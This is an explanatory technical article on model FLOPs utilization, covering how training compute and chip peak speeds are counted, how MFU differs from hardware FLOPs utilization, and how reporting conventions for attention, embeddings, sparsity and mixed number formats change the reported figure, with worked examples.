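# Model FLOPs utilization: how efficiently frontier training runs use their hardware

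## What is being counted when people speak of FLOPs and peak speed?

Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) is the share of a computing cluster's theoretical peak arithmetic speed used for the calculations that training a model requires. Companies train large language models on thousands of specialised chips at once, and in practice no cluster reaches the speed on its chips' specification sheets. Engineers use MFU to judge how well a training run uses its hardware. Outside analysts assume a value for MFU to estimate how much calculation went into a model whose developer has published little. Both uses depend on the amount of arithmetic a model needs and the top speed of the chips.

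### Counts and rates

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers that a computer stores in a form of scientific notation. "FLOPs" is the plural, a count of operations, while FLOP/s is a rate, the number of operations per second. The two differ as miles differ from miles per hour, but they are easy to confuse because the spellings are so similar, especially when chipmakers write the rate as "FLOPS". *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) uses the slash for the rate, which is safer. A teraFLOP is a trillion (10^12) operations, a petaFLOP is a thousand teraFLOPs, and an exaFLOP is a thousand petaFLOPs.

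Chips usually carry out a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one fused step. Some authors count that step as one operation, but Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, counts it as two in its *Estimation* guide because chipmakers do so when they state a chip's speed. If the arithmetic and the chip speed followed different conventions, any utilization figure would be half or double the correct value.

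### One training step

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model consists mostly of numbers called parameters, or weights, which training adjusts to make the model good at predicting the next token.

Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook* divides each training step into three parts. In the forward pass, the software runs a batch of text through the model's layers and gets a prediction for each token. In the backward pass, it works from the last layer to the first and calculates the gradients, which measure how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. Finally, it moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error.

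A training run processes a large batch of tokens before each update of the model's parameters. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025), a report from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a benchmark that trains GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020. Each batch holds 256 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 524,000 tokens.

### Six operations per parameter per token

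Nearly all of a large model's parameters are in matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million parameters. To produce one output for one token, the chip multiplies each of the 4,096 inputs by its own parameter and adds the product to a running total. Each parameter therefore requires one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2 FLOPs, so the whole layer requires about 34 million FLOPs per token.

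The backward pass takes twice as many FLOPs as the forward pass because it needs two matrix multiplications of the same size as the forward pass's one. One gives the gradients for the layer's parameters, which the update uses. The other gives the gradients for the layer's inputs, which the previous layer needs to calculate its own gradients.

An online textbook written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers sets this out in matrix form in How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*. Let X hold the inputs for T tokens, with p numbers each, and let W be the layer's p × q matrix of parameters. Then:

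- forward pass: Y = XW, which takes 2Tpq FLOPs
- gradient for the parameters: Xᵀ × (gradient of Y), another 2Tpq
- gradient for the inputs: (gradient of Y) × Wᵀ, another 2Tpq

That makes 6Tpq in all. Since pq is the number of parameters in the layer, the cost is 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, and adding up the layers gives the rule for a whole training run:

**C ≈ 6ND**

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The rule goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, who wrote it as 6NBS, with batch size B times number of steps S in place of D. For a model of 100 billion parameters trained on one trillion tokens, it gives 6 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

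This sum omits the parameter update, which is too small to matter. The update takes perhaps a couple of dozen operations per parameter and happens once per batch, while the forward and backward passes for a batch of 524,000 tokens take more than three million operations per parameter.

Attention is a more serious omission. It compares each token with others in the same sequence by multiplying intermediate results together, without using any parameters. The number of operations this takes per token grows with the length of the sequence. For a typical layout, How To Scale Your Model gives the ratio of attention's operations to the 6ND count as the sequence length divided by eight times the model's width (how many numbers represent each token between layers). With a width of 8,192 and sequences of 8,192 tokens, attention adds an eighth to the count. At about 65,000 tokens, it takes as many operations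 as everything else combined. Kaplan and colleagues could leave it out because most of their runs used sequences of only 1,024 tokens. More recent papers often keep the six operations and add a separate term for attention, as *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing model, does.

When a model does not use all its parameters for every token, N counts only the active parameters, the ones a given token passes through. This is the case in mixture-of-experts models, where many layers contain a set of parallel blocks, the "experts", and a small router sends each token through only a few of them. A mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters, 100 billion of them active, therefore needs roughly the same 6 × 10^23 FLOP for a trillion tokens as the ordinary model above.

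### How a manufacturer arrives at a peak

AI chips are designed around the same multiplications. Pedersen and colleagues cite a figure of 99.8% for matrix multiplication's share of the FLOPs in a layer of a transformer, the design behind almost all large language models. Matrix multiplication also suits hardware unusually well. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ operations on 2n² numbers, so doubling n means eight times the arithmetic on four times the data. A chip can therefore do more operations with each number it fetches from memory when the matrices are larger.

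Chip designers have therefore put most of their effort into this one operation. A GPU (graphics processing unit) from NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI accelerators, contains many small processors that work side by side. The standard data-centre version of the H100, a GPU announced in 2022 and still the usual reference point, has 132 of these processors, each with four tensor cores (NVIDIA, 2022). A tensor core is a circuit built only to multiply small tiles of two matrices and add the result to a third. Together, a processor's four tensor cores perform 4,096 FLOPs per clock cycle in 16-bit format, while its ordinary arithmetic units perform 256 in 32-bit format.

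The peak is then a product of three numbers:

132 processors × 4,096 FLOPs per cycle × 1.83 billion cycles per second ≈ 989 trillion FLOP/s

Peak speed can be calculated without running anything on the chip. The calculation assumes that every tensor core does useful work on every cycle and that the clock stays at its maximum, although a chip under heavy load often runs slower.

The peak also depends on the number format, meaning how many bits the chip uses for each number. An 8-bit number can take only 256 values, but it needs half the storage of a 16-bit number, and the tensor cores can process twice as many per second. The table gives peaks for the H100 and for the GPU in NVIDIA's later GB200 system, based on Pedersen and colleagues' calculations.

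| Number format | Bits per number | H100 peak (trillion FLOP/s) | GB200 peak, per GPU (trillion FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 or FP16 | 16 | 989 | 2,500 |
| FP8 | 8 | 1,979 | 5,000 |
| NVFP4 | 4 | not supported | 10,000 |

The peak speed changes across these rows, but the number of FLOPs a model needs stays the same, because a multiplication counts as one operation at any precision.

NVIDIA's H100 product page lists 1,979 teraFLOPS for 16-bit arithmetic, double the figure above. The higher number applies to matrices with structured sparsity, where two of every four values are zero and the chip can skip them. Training runs for large language models normally do not meet this condition, so 989 teraFLOPS is the right figure for them.

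### Splitting the work

At its 16-bit peak, one H100 would need about 19 years to perform 6 × 10^23 FLOP. It could not hold the model either: 100 billion parameters at 16 bits take up 200 gigabytes, before any gradients, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. A perfect cluster of 1,024 H100s would finish in just under seven days, provided that engineers could divide the job evenly among them. There are several ways to divide it, which NVIDIA's *Parallelisms Guide* describes:

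- Data parallelism gives each group of chips its own copy of the model and its own part of the batch, and sums the gradients of all the copies before each update.
- Tensor parallelism divides the matrices inside a single layer among several chips.
- Pipeline parallelism places successive layers on different chips, so that each batch passes from one group to the next.
- Expert parallelism puts the different experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips.

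Large training runs split the work in several ways at once. The GPT-3 benchmark that Patel and Nishball describe uses 128 H100s, with four copies of the model on 32 GPUs each. Within each copy, every layer is split across four GPUs, so the 32 GPUs form eight pipeline stages. All these arrangements require the chips to send each other data, and a chip adds nothing to the run's total FLOPs while it waits for data.

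### The same chips at different speeds

How much time a cluster loses in this way depends heavily on software. During 2024, speed on that same benchmark rose from 34% to 54% of the 16-bit peak, with the model and the 128 H100s unchanged. Patel and Nishball report this as a 57% gain in training throughput and credit it entirely to better software from NVIDIA, including faster matrix routines and communication code that uses fewer of the GPU's processors.

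Rearranging the work can have an effect of similar size. In *Generalized Tensor Parallelism*, Fan, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) compared a new way of scheduling data transfers with existing NVIDIA software on 256 to 1,024 GPUs. The new schedule ran 1.05 to 1.55 times as fast across three mixture-of-experts models. It ran 1.27 to 1.31 times as fast as a layout that used pipeline parallelism and that engineers had already tuned, which means the tuned layout had left more than a fifth of the attainable speed unused. These results come from a developer's tests of its own method.

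Some losses are accidental. Pedersen and colleagues describe a robotics model being trained on 256 H100s at NVIDIA, where someone had left a debugging option on in the shared code. Every time GPUs exchanged data, the option added a round of checks over slow connections between CPUs. The tensor cores sat idle for most of each step. When the team removed the option, utilization rose 2.5-fold.

Raw speed alone would not have revealed any of this to someone who didn't already know what speed to expect. Fan and colleagues report 13.0 exaFLOP/s on 12,288 of NVIDIA's newer GB300 GPUs, or about 1,060 trillion FLOP/s per GPU. That is more than an H100's theoretical peak in 16-bit format, but the GB300 has a much higher peak, so the comparison is little help in judging how well either chip is being used. Dividing the achieved speed by the peak puts different chips on one scale and shows roughly how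 much room is left for improvement. *Performance metrics*, from the documentation of Google's MaxText training library, notes that hardware at 25% utilization could in principle run four times as fast. For the model of 100 billion parameters on 1,024 H100s, raising utilization from 34% to 54% would cut training from about 20 days to 13.

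## How are MFU and HFU calculated?

Google trained PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model announced in April 2022, on 6,144 of its own TPU v4 chips. Narang and Chowdhery (2022), in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, put the efficiency of the run at 57.8%, while Google's note *Benchmarking FLOPs utilization on TPU v4* gives 46%. Both figures are correct. The higher one is hardware FLOPs utilization (HFU), which includes every operation the chips carried out, and the lower one is model FLOPs utilization (MFU), which includes only the operations the model required.

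Google introduced MFU in its paper on PaLM. Most earlier reports had used HFU, according to NVIDIA's guide to measuring GPU efficiency (2026). Training software often does part of the arithmetic twice to save memory, and this repeated work raises HFU without advancing the training.

Google defines MFU as the number of tokens a system processes per second, divided by the number it would process if every chip ran at peak speed the whole time. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues, 2022) divides the FLOPs for one forward and one backward pass, which depend only on the model, by the time a step takes, and then by the chips' combined peak speed. Both definitions give the same result. MaxText divides the time a step would take at peak speed by the time it actually took, which is often the easiest version to use.

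### The formula

Written out for a language model, the calculation is:

**MFU = R × (6N + 12LHQT) / (n × P)**

- R: tokens the whole cluster processes per second
- N: the model's parameters (only the active ones in a mixture-of-experts model)
- L: the number of layers
- H: the number of attention heads in each layer
- Q: the size of each head
- T: the sequence length in tokens
- n: the number of chips
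- P: the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s

The expression in the first pair of brackets is the number of model FLOPs per token. It is six operations per parameter plus a term for attention. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (Hagemann, Weinbach and colleagues, 2023) takes this count from the PaLM paper and gives the code used to calculate it.

The attention term comes from two multiplications. Each layer has H attention heads, and each head represents a token by lists of Q numbers. To process one token, a head multiplies that token's list with the lists of all T tokens in the sequence, which gives T scores and takes 2QT operations. The head then uses the scores as weights to add up another set of T lists, which takes 2QT more. Across L layers, the forward pass needs 4LHQT operations per token. The backward pass needs twice as many, so the total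 is 12LHQT. In most models H × Q equals the model's width, so the number of layers, the width and the sequence length are enough to calculate the total.

Developers still adjust the count to suit their models. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, subtracts the embedding parameters from N. These form the table that turns each incoming token into a list of numbers, and looking up a row takes no multiplication. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) leaves out attention, which made up about 2% of the model FLOPs in its pretraining setup. It reports a steady-state pretraining MFU of 21%, measured against the 16-bit peak of NVIDIA's B300 Max-Q GPU, so including attention would have added less than half a percentage point. Other such choices can change MFU much more.

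MFU can be calculated without access to the chips, using the operation count from the model's design, the manufacturer's peak figure and the measured training speed. Hagemann and colleagues calculated an MFU of 49.5% for LLaMA, a 65-billion-parameter model from Meta, using Meta's report that its code processed around 380 tokens per second on each of 2,048 A100 GPUs. Their figure is a share of the 16-bit peak and includes attention but not recomputation. MFU can also be calculated in a simulator, as in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026). The same paper distinguishes MFU from the "GPU utilization" figure shown by monitoring tools, which can stay high while a chip is mostly moving data to and from memory.

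### A worked example

In *MegaScale*, Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2024) describe a system that ByteDance built for training on more than 10,000 GPUs. For comparison, they also timed Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's open-source training software, on clusters of several sizes to study how utilization changes with scale. One test used a 175-billion-parameter model on 3,072 A100s, the generation of GPU before the H100.

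The model had 96 layers and a width of 12,288. Each step covered 6,144 sequences of 2,048 tokens and took 29.02 seconds, which makes about 433,600 tokens per second. An A100's 16-bit peak is 312 trillion FLOP/s. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. The parameters require 6 × 175 billion = 1.05 × 10^12 FLOPs per token.
2. Attention requires 12 × 96 × 12,288 × 2,048 ≈ 0.03 × 10^12 FLOPs per token.
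3. Together that is about 1.08 × 10^12 FLOPs per token. At 433,600 tokens per second, the cluster performs 4.68 × 10^17 model FLOPs per second.
4. The peak of the whole cluster is 3,072 × 312 trillion ≈ 9.58 × 10^17 FLOP/s.
5. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an MFU of **48.8%**.

Without the attention term, the formula would give 47.5%. Jiang and colleagues report 48.7%, which differs by a tenth of a point from the result with attention included. The difference is probably due to rounding, since the stated layers, width and vocabulary imply about 174.7 billion parameters, and the formula gives 48.7% with that number.

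Attention adds less than 3% here because the sequences are short compared with the width of the model. For this older type of layer, the ratio is the sequence length divided by six times the width. The rule of thumb in How To Scale Your Model uses eight instead of six because it is for newer layers, which have more parameters for the same width. With sequences of 32,768 tokens, attention would add about 44%, and leaving it out would give a far lower MFU for the same run.

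At the measured speed, an MFU of 48.7%, the cluster would process 300 billion tokens in eight days, compared with slightly less than four at 100% MFU. Both figures count only training steps, not time lost to breakdowns and restarts.

### Recomputation and HFU

HFU has the same denominator as MFU. Its numerator is the number of operations the chips execute per second, including any that the software repeats.

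Most of the repetition comes from a shortage of memory. In the backward pass, the chip calculates the gradient for a layer's parameters from the layer's inputs, so it needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, called activations, again. *How To Scale Your Model* calculates that storing all the activations at 16 bits would take about 84 terabytes for a model with 64 layers and a width of 8,192 that trains on four million tokens per batch. That is the entire memory of more than a thousand H100s.

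The usual way around this is activation recomputation, also called activation checkpointing or rematerialization. The software keeps only some of the activations, typically the input to each layer, and discards the rest. When the backward pass reaches a layer, the software reruns that layer's forward pass to recover the missing values. If it does this for every layer, the chips carry out eight operations per parameter per token: two in the first forward pass, two in the repeated one and four in the backward pass. The model requires only six of these, so HFU is a third higher than MFU.

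Recomputation can account for most of the gap between MFU and HFU, but other operations also count towards HFU. MaxText mentions the extra steps that some mixture-of-experts code performs to rearrange tokens before sending them to the experts. A different program could train the same model without these steps.

Recomputation can still make training faster. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, tested it with a 145-billion-parameter model on 128 A100s. With small batches, recomputation lowered the training speed by up to a third. But it also freed enough memory for much larger batches, which kept the GPUs from standing idle between pipeline stages and raised the speed to as much as twice the best result without recomputation. If the speed doubled, MFU would double too, but HFU would rise about 2.7-fold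 because each token would also take a third more operations.

### Why MFU replaced HFU

Korthikanti and colleagues at NVIDIA looked for a way to avoid most of the repeated work, and their results clearly show the difference between MFU and HFU. They trained a 530-billion-parameter model on 280 A100s, with 280 sequences of 2,048 tokens in each step, and compared two ways of running it.

The first version recomputed every layer in full. The second used selective recomputation, which repeats only the part of attention between comparing the tokens and adding up the results. That part takes up a lot of memory but involves few operations, so repeating it saves 65% of the memory for activations in a model of this shape and adds 1.6% more FLOPs. The second version also used sequence parallelism, which spreads some of the remaining activations over several GPUs, so the difference in speed isn't all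 due to recomputation. In a separate test on one layer of a smaller model, sequence parallelism alone saved about 3% of the time.

A step took 49.05 seconds with full recomputation and 37.83 seconds with the new method. For the faster version, Korthikanti and colleagues give an MFU of 56.0% and an HFU of 57.0%. They don't give either figure for the slower version on 280 GPUs, but both can be calculated from published formulas.

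The formula in their appendix gives 1.85 × 10^18 FLOPs per step for the model. At peak speed, 280 A100s would take 21.2 seconds to do this. The step actually took 49.05 seconds, so the MFU is 21.2 / 49.05, or 43.2%. HFU also counts the second forward pass. Narayanan and colleagues' formula, which includes that pass, gives 2.47 × 10^18 FLOPs, or about 28.3 seconds at peak speed, so the HFU is 57.6%.

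| | Full recomputation | Selective recomputation |
|---|---|---|
| Time per step | 49.05 seconds | 37.83 seconds |
| FLOPs the model requires per step | 1.85 × 10^18 | 1.85 × 10^18 |
| FLOPs the GPUs execute per step | 2.47 × 10^18 | 1.88 × 10^18 |
| MFU | 43.2% (derived) | 56.0% |
| HFU | 57.6% (derived) | 57.0% |

Training became 30% faster and MFU rose by the same proportion, but HFU fell slightly. An engineer who relied on HFU would have concluded that the new method made no difference or was slightly worse. The GPUs were about equally busy with both methods, but with full recomputation a quarter of their work repeated earlier computation.

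The derived MFU is consistent with a larger test in the same paper. On 2,240 GPUs, Korthikanti and colleagues report an MFU of 42.1% with full recomputation and 54.2% with their method.

### Converting older figures

Full recomputation uses eight operations for every six the model needs, so multiplying an HFU figure by 6/8, or 0.75, gives the MFU. Google does this in its TPU v4 note to compare its chips' results with those of Narayanan and colleagues, whose operation count includes the second forward pass. They reported 43% to 52% of the A100's 16-bit peak for models of 1.7 billion to a trillion parameters, which Google converts to 32% to 39%.

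The conversion is fair, although Google had an interest in the comparison because the note promotes its own chips. Narayanan and colleagues state that their count assumes recomputation, and leaving out the repeated work also lowered PaLM's figure by almost 12 points.

Mixing up the two conventions leads to planning errors. Narayanan and colleagues estimate that 1,024 A100s, at 140 trillion FLOP/s each, would take 34 days to train GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens. They use eight operations per parameter per token because their 140 trillion includes recomputation. Combining the same speed with the usual six operations would give an incorrect estimate of about 25 days.

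Multiplying HFU by 0.75 gives MFU only if the software repeats the whole forward pass, and PaLM is an exception. Its HFU of 57.8% would convert to an MFU of 43%, but Google reports 46%, which is about 0.80 times the HFU. That would fit a run that repeated roughly three quarters of the forward pass.

Partial recomputation is common. IBM Research says its training code recomputes only one in every few blocks of the model, depending on how much memory is free. This raised the training speed of a 13-billion-parameter model by 10%, and a 7-billion-parameter model needed no recomputation at all. If the software recomputes half of the layers, the correct factor for converting HFU to MFU is 6/7, or about 0.86. For Korthikanti and colleagues' selective method, it is 0.98. Applying 0.75, the factor for full recomputation, to their HFU of 57.0% would give 43%, which is the MFU of the slower version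 they had replaced.

Hagemann and colleagues converted some of the same Megatron-LM results differently and got slightly higher values. For an 18-billion-parameter model on 256 GPUs, they got 34.2%, while multiplying by 0.75 gives 32.5%. Their figure is higher because they left attention out when they estimated the length of a training step but included it when they calculated the MFU. They estimated the step at 8.93 seconds, using eight operations per parameter per token. The full operation count from Narayanan and colleagues gives a step of about 9.4 seconds and an MFU of 32.5%, so the 0.75 factor is more reliable here.

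For most reports from before 2022, the conversion is probably accurate to within a few percentage points if the report makes clear that the software recomputed every layer. Without that information, the true MFU could be anywhere from three quarters of the reported figure to the full figure.

### What a high MFU does not show

MFU measures speed, but a low value doesn't show why a run is slow. Chips may be waiting for data from other chips or doing work that the formula leaves out. NVIDIA cites a 2021 study of BERT, an earlier language model, in which matrix multiplications made up nearly all the FLOPs but only 61% of the running time. The rest of the time went to operations such as normalization, which involve little arithmetic and a lot of memory traffic. A model needs these operations, but they add almost nothing to its MFU.

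A high MFU doesn't prove that the training was worthwhile. A model with far more active parameters than it needs could have a high MFU and still waste most of its computing time, because the numerator grows with the size of the model whether or not the extra parameters improve it. Large models also tend to score well because chips handle large matrices more efficiently. In Korthikanti and colleagues' tests, MFU was 41.5% for a model with 22 billion parameters and 56.3% for one with a trillion, but the smaller model processed about 930 tokens per second on each GPU and the larger one fewer than 30. Which model makes better use of the hardware depends on how capable each one becomes, which MFU doesn't measure.

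The design of a model can affect MFU in less obvious ways. Hagemann and colleagues warn that their results, which reach 70.5% for a 13-billion-parameter model on 64 A100s, may look somewhat too good next to others because their models use a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. Google says PaLM's 46% is not directly comparable with the MFU of standard models because PaLM's layers run the attention and feedforward blocks in parallel, while standard models run them one after the other.

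In tests by Jiang and colleagues on 256 GPUs, this layout alone raised the MFU of a 175-billion-parameter model from 47.7% to 52.3%. Later in the same series, tripling the batch size raised it from 62.3% to 65.3%. Either change could have made the model learn less from each token, offsetting some of the extra speed, and MFU does not measure this. They checked it separately by training a 13-billion-parameter model. With the new layout and a form of attention that needs less computation, the model's error after more than 100 billion tokens was comparable to that of the standard design. With four times the usual batch size and a different method of updating the parameters, it reached the same error as with the usual setup after about 250 billion tokens.

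## Which reporting choices change the figure without changing the speed?

In *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, Hu (2026) timed Meta's eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 32 NVIDIA GB200 GPUs. In 16-bit format, each GPU processed 18,812 tokens per second, which Hu reports as an MFU of 43.58%. Other authors' conventions would give 34%, 39% or 46% for the same measurement, and copying the wrong number from NVIDIA's specifications would give 22%.

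The first row of the table gives Hu's own figure. The others are calculated from the model's published dimensions and the same 18,812 tokens per second.

| What the author counts | FLOPs per token (billion) | Peak per GPU (trillion FLOP/s) | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention, no input embeddings (Hu) | 57.9 | 2,500 | 43.6% |
| The same, plus input embeddings | 61.1 | 2,500 | 46.0% |
| Half of attention, no input embeddings | 51.5 | 2,500 | 38.7% |
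| No attention, no input embeddings | 45.0 | 2,500 | 33.9% |
| Hu's count, with the sparsity peak | 57.9 | 5,000 | 21.8% |

### Attention in full, by half or not at all

A language model predicts each token from the ones before it, so a causal mask blocks comparisons with later tokens. Of the T² pairs in a sequence of T tokens, the mask leaves T(T + 1)/2, which is 10 of 16 for four tokens and about half for 8,192. The attention term in the MFU formula, 12LHQT, counts all T² pairs. Some authors allow for the mask and use 6LHQT instead.

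Both the full count and the half count are common. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) compares several published formulas and identifies their treatment of attention as the most important difference. Kaplan and colleagues' formula matches the half count, while Narayanan and colleagues' matches the full one. *FlashAttention-2* (2023), which presents a fast routine for calculating attention, acknowledges a case for halving the term but keeps the full count for consistency with earlier papers. *FlashAttention-3* (2024) halves the term when testing its routine on its own. It also counts some recomputation in the backward pass, so those speeds are closer to HFU than to MFU. MaxText changed from the full count to the half count, so the same run would have shown a lower MFU after the update.

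*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports MFU for the Chinese company DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts model, V3, counting either all of the attention computation or half of it. The model was trained on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between GPUs, and each step took 19.926 seconds. Counting full attention gives 432 trillion FLOP/s per GPU and an MFU of 43.73%, while counting half gives 385 trillion and 38.94%. The choice of count changed MFU by 4.8 percentage points, compared with about 0.05 for the choice between the two network designs that the test was meant to compare.

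Based on these two figures, half of attention accounts for 4.79 percentage points of MFU, so all of it accounts for 9.58. Without attention, MFU would be about 34.2%, which means attention makes up about 22% of the full FLOP count for this model.

Attention made up only about 2% of the FLOPs in Beam's pretraining, partly because the developers packed several documents into each training sequence and let tokens attend only to others in the same document, which removes most of the token pairs. MaxText's estimates are much higher, at around 10% for sequences of 8,000 tokens and perhaps 90% for 128,000. If those shares count attention in full, counting only half of it would lower a reported MFU of 40% to 38% for the shorter sequences and 22% for the longer ones.

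At a million tokens, leaving attention out of the FLOP count greatly understates utilization. *Context Parallelism for Scalable Million-Token Inference* (2024) counts the FLOPs needed to read a prompt of that length with Llama 3 405B. The parameters require 8.1 × 10^17 FLOPs and attention, even after halving, requires 4.1 × 10^18. A count based on parameters alone would report about a sixth of the true utilization.

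The half count is closer to the definition of MFU, because masked operations contribute nothing to the result. But it is correct only for models that apply a causal mask to the whole sequence. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) includes a model that fills in missing tokens using the text on both sides. That model needs all T² pairs, so its attention requires about twice as many operations as an ordinary language model's.

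Models with sliding-window attention need far fewer than half of the token pairs, because each token attends only to a fixed number of recent tokens. With a window of 1,024 and a sequence of 8,192, the model needs about 12% of the pairs, so counting all of them would overstate attention compute more than eightfold. *flops utils*, a page in NVIDIA's training software documentation, lists a separate function for adding up these windows.

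### Embeddings, output layers and experts

The model in Hu's test has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and a width of 4,096, so its input embedding table holds 525 million parameters, or 6.5% of the total. Hu leaves this lookup table out of the count, as *CCL-Bench 1.0* does. Including it, by multiplying all the model's parameters by six, would raise the MFU from 43.6% to 46.0%.

The output layer has as many parameters as the input embedding table in this model, but it multiplies every one of them to score the words in the vocabulary. Removing it as well would lower the figure to 41.2% and leave out work that the GPUs have to do. In models that use one table for both purposes, subtracting "the embeddings" leaves out the same work. *ForgeTrain* (2026) avoids the problem by adding up the operations in each part of the model. It rejects the 6ND rule because the rule omits attention and miscounts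 both the vocabulary layer and some of the matrices that feed attention.

For models that handle images, MFU also depends on which parts of the model are counted. The training tool lmms-engine counts only the language model's computation and leaves out the network that processes images and video, although its *Model FLOPs Utilization (MFU) Reference* calls that network's share of the work "non-negligible". A run with many images will therefore show a lower MFU than a text-only run even if the GPUs are equally busy with necessary work.

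The reported MFU of a mixture-of-experts model depends on whether the calculation counts all parameters or only the active ones. *Beam Model Technical Report* lists 501.3 billion total parameters and 23.4 billion active ones. Counting all of them would raise Beam's MFU from 21% to 450%, an obvious mistake because MFU cannot exceed 100%. The same mistake would be harder to notice in a model with only three times as many total as active parameters, where it would raise a poor 15% to a respectable 45%.

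Most papers count active parameters, including *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026), which describes training software for Huawei's Ascend chips. The cloud provider CoreWeave also recommends this in its documentation and tells customers to use the same active count in every comparison. *CCL-Bench 1.0*, however, uses the total parameter count if a contributor doesn't supply the active count. Training software can also miscount the operations of an unusual model design.

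### Dense peaks, sparsity peaks and adjusted peaks

NVIDIA specifies a 16-bit speed of 360 petaFLOP/s for a rack of 72 GB200 GPUs, or 5,000 trillion FLOP/s per GPU. This figure assumes matrices with structured sparsity, so Hu halves it to get the dense peak of 2,500 trillion FLOP/s. Using the sparse peak instead would halve the MFU to 21.8%, making a well-tuned run appear to have serious problems.

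Readers can't always tell from the number alone which peak an author used. For the H100, 1,979 trillion FLOP/s is both the 16-bit peak with sparsity and the 8-bit peak without it. Using the sparse 16-bit peak would be a mistake for an ordinary training run, but the 8-bit peak may be reasonable for a run in FP8.

If a paper gives both the achieved speed and the MFU, a reader can recover the peak by dividing the speed by the MFU. For DeepSeek-V3, 432 trillion FLOP/s divided by 0.4373 is about 988 trillion FLOP/s, which matches the dense 16-bit peak to within rounding. *HyperParallel-FSDP* uses the same method on training logs and recovers a peak of about 353 trillion FLOP/s per chip, which confirms that two of the systems it compares used the same peak to calculate MFU.

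Some authors lower the peak to what the chip can reach on a particular task. *Ragged Paged Attention* (2026) does this for a program that runs attention on Google's TPUs. If each attention head has a size of 128, the chip's matrix unit may reach at most half its normal speed, so the paper halves the peak. A program that reaches 30% of the advertised peak then has an MFU of 60%. This is a fair way to judge the program, since better code could not remove the limit, but it hides the speed lost by choosing a model that fits the chip badly. The result also isn't comparable with an ordinary MFU.

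### Runs that mix number formats

DeepSeek trained V3 largely in an 8-bit format (FP8), but calculated its MFU from the 16-bit peak. Against the 8-bit peak of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, the same run would have an MFU of 21.8% counting all of the attention matrix, or 19.5% counting half. Neither peak is quite right, because some of the arithmetic used a 16-bit format.

The usual rules don't settle which peak speed to use as the denominator when a run mixes number formats, as "FP8 training" nearly always does. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* defines the denominator as the peak for the format in use, and CoreWeave gives the same advice. *CCL-Bench 1.0* always uses the 16-bit peak. In *Puro-2B* (2026), a report on training a small model cheaply on consumer GPUs, FP8 operations made up 72% of the computation.

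Pedersen and colleagues at NVIDIA use an effective peak instead:

**P_eff = (F₁ + F₂ + …) / (F₁/P₁ + F₂/P₂ + …)**

Here F₁ is the number of FLOPs in the first format, P₁ is the chip's peak in that format, and so on. The denominator is the shortest time in which the chip could do all the work, one format after another. Dividing the total work by that time gives the harmonic mean of the peaks, weighted by FLOPs. An ordinary average would be too high, because the chip takes longer to do the same number of operations in the slower format. If a GB200 did half its operations at 2,500 trillion FLOP/s and half at 5,000 trillion, its effective peak would be 3,333 trillion, while the ordinary average is 3,750 trillion.

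*LLMQ* (2025), which presents training software for consumer GPUs, provides numbers for a full example. For each token, its seven-billion-parameter model needs 39.2 billion FLOPs in FP8 and 3.9 billion in 16-bit format. The GPU is an RTX 4090, a gaming card with a 16-bit peak of 165.2 trillion FLOP/s. Taking the FP8 peak as twice that:

1. The FP8 work needs at least 39.2 billion / 330.4 trillion = 119 microseconds per token.
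2. The 16-bit work needs at least 3.9 billion / 165.2 trillion = 24 microseconds.
3. The minimum is therefore about 142 microseconds for 43.1 billion FLOPs, which makes an effective peak of 303 trillion FLOP/s.
4. The card actually processed about 4,300 tokens per second, or one every 233 microseconds. The MFU is 142 / 233, or **61%**.

This matches the published figure. The 8-bit peak alone would give 56%, and the 16-bit peak would give 112%.

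When the same card trained the same model entirely in 16-bit format, it processed only 2,700 tokens per second, but its MFU was 71%. FP8 made training 59% faster but lowered the MFU by ten points, because the hardware's theoretical peak speed rose more than its actual speed.

The difference is larger with 4-bit numbers. Hu's fastest run used a 4-bit format for the matrices inside each layer and processed 37,877 tokens per second on each GPU, about twice the 16-bit rate. Hu reports a "BF16 MFU" of 87.74% for this run and explains that the measure can exceed 100% because it compares 4-bit work with a 16-bit peak. About 41.9 billion of the 57.9 billion FLOPs per token were in the 4-bit format. With a 4-bit peak of 10,000 trillion FLOP/s, the effective peak for this mix is roughly 5,460 trillion FLOP/s, which gives an MFU of 40%, slightly lower than the 16-bit run's 43.6%.

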